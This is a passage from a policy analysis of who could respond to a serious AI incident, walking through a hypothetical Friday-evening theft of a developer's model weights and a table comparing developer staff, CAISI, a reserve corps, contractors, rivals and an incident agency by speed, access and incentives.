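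Another problem is that the agency would get its investigative powers only after the incident was over, though responders need the logs most during the emergency. The first notice need only briefly describe what had happened, its effects and the company's response. Ortega's scheme also covers only publicly released models, so it wouldn't have applied to OpenAI's test models in July. Congress could probably fix both gaps fairly easily by making access immediate and extending the scheme to internal models. The lack of staff would be harder to fix, and the scheme would probably work only together with a bigger CAISI or a reserve corps.

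### Weights stolen at 6 p.m. on a Friday

Suppose a developer's security team notices at 6 p.m. on a Friday that an intruder has started copying the weights of its newest model. At one gigabit per second, copying a one-terabyte file would take about two and a quarter hours. Only people who already have access to the developer's network could stop the copying in time. Officials would then need to know who has the weights, where the model might run and what it could do without its safeguards.

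The table compares who could help. Entries marked E rest on evidence, meaning a documented case, a known delay or a written rule (including a proposed one), and those marked J rest on judgement. The reserve corps, the larger CAISI and the incident agency don't exist yet, so their entries assume that Congress has created and funded them.

| Group | In 6 hours | In 3 days | In 3 weeks | What they can see | What they stand to gain or lose |
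|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | Engineers on call (E) | Senior researchers, in Washington if needed (E) | The same people (J) | Their own logs and tests (E), not the thief's servers (J) | Jobs, shares, lawsuits (E) |
| Permanent institute | A duty team (J) | About 20 people at CAISI's 2025 size (E), up to 100 under the CNAS plan (J) | The same (J) | Models it tested earlier (E), logs if the developer agrees (J) | Reputation, favour with the White House (J) |
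| Reserve corps | A few people by phone (J) | A first team (J) | Rotating teams, minus those whose employers keep them (J) | Classified evidence, and whatever the developer shares (J) | Often pay and shares from another AI company (E) |
| Retained contractors | A duty team working remotely (J) | A team on site (J) | Several teams (J) | The developer's network, if it lets them in (J) | Fees from government and developers (J) |
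| Company secondees | Only those already in post (E) | No new ones (E) | No new ones (E) | Government files, and little from their firm (J) | Pay and shares from their firm (E) |
| Rivals' staff | Security teams by phone (J) | A few engineers (J) | A joint team, if lawyers agree (J) | Their own systems (J), rarely the victim's private data (E) | A competitor's customers and secrets, or a theft of their own (J) |
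| Evaluators and academics | Individuals by phone (J) | A small team (J) | A larger team (J) | What the developer shows them (E) | Future access and funding (J) |
| Incident agency | Perhaps nobody, since the developer has 24 hours to report (E) | Its own staff, however many it has (J) | The same (J) | A short notice first, full records later (E) | Blame if containment fails (J) |

The evidence for the developer's speed comes from June, when Anthropic switched off two models within five hours of receiving an order and had senior technical staff in Washington two days later. The entries for secondees reflect the three to six months a new loan usually takes. The entry on rivals' access is based on the BP spill, a rather distant comparison. Contractors would probably take weeks to arrive without a retainer.

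The proposals make little difference to who can stop the copying in the first few hours. A resident examiner could confirm what was happening and call officials, but the developer's security team would still have to cut the connection.

After a model was stolen, the FBI and intelligence agencies would look for the thief, and the developer would mostly want them to succeed. But the developer would have more reason to play down what the thief could do with the model, because a frightening answer could bring lawsuits and new restrictions. If CAISI had tested the model before release, its staff could give officials their own answer without waiting for the company's. Reservists could then help officials work out which hospitals, banks or software projects to warn first.
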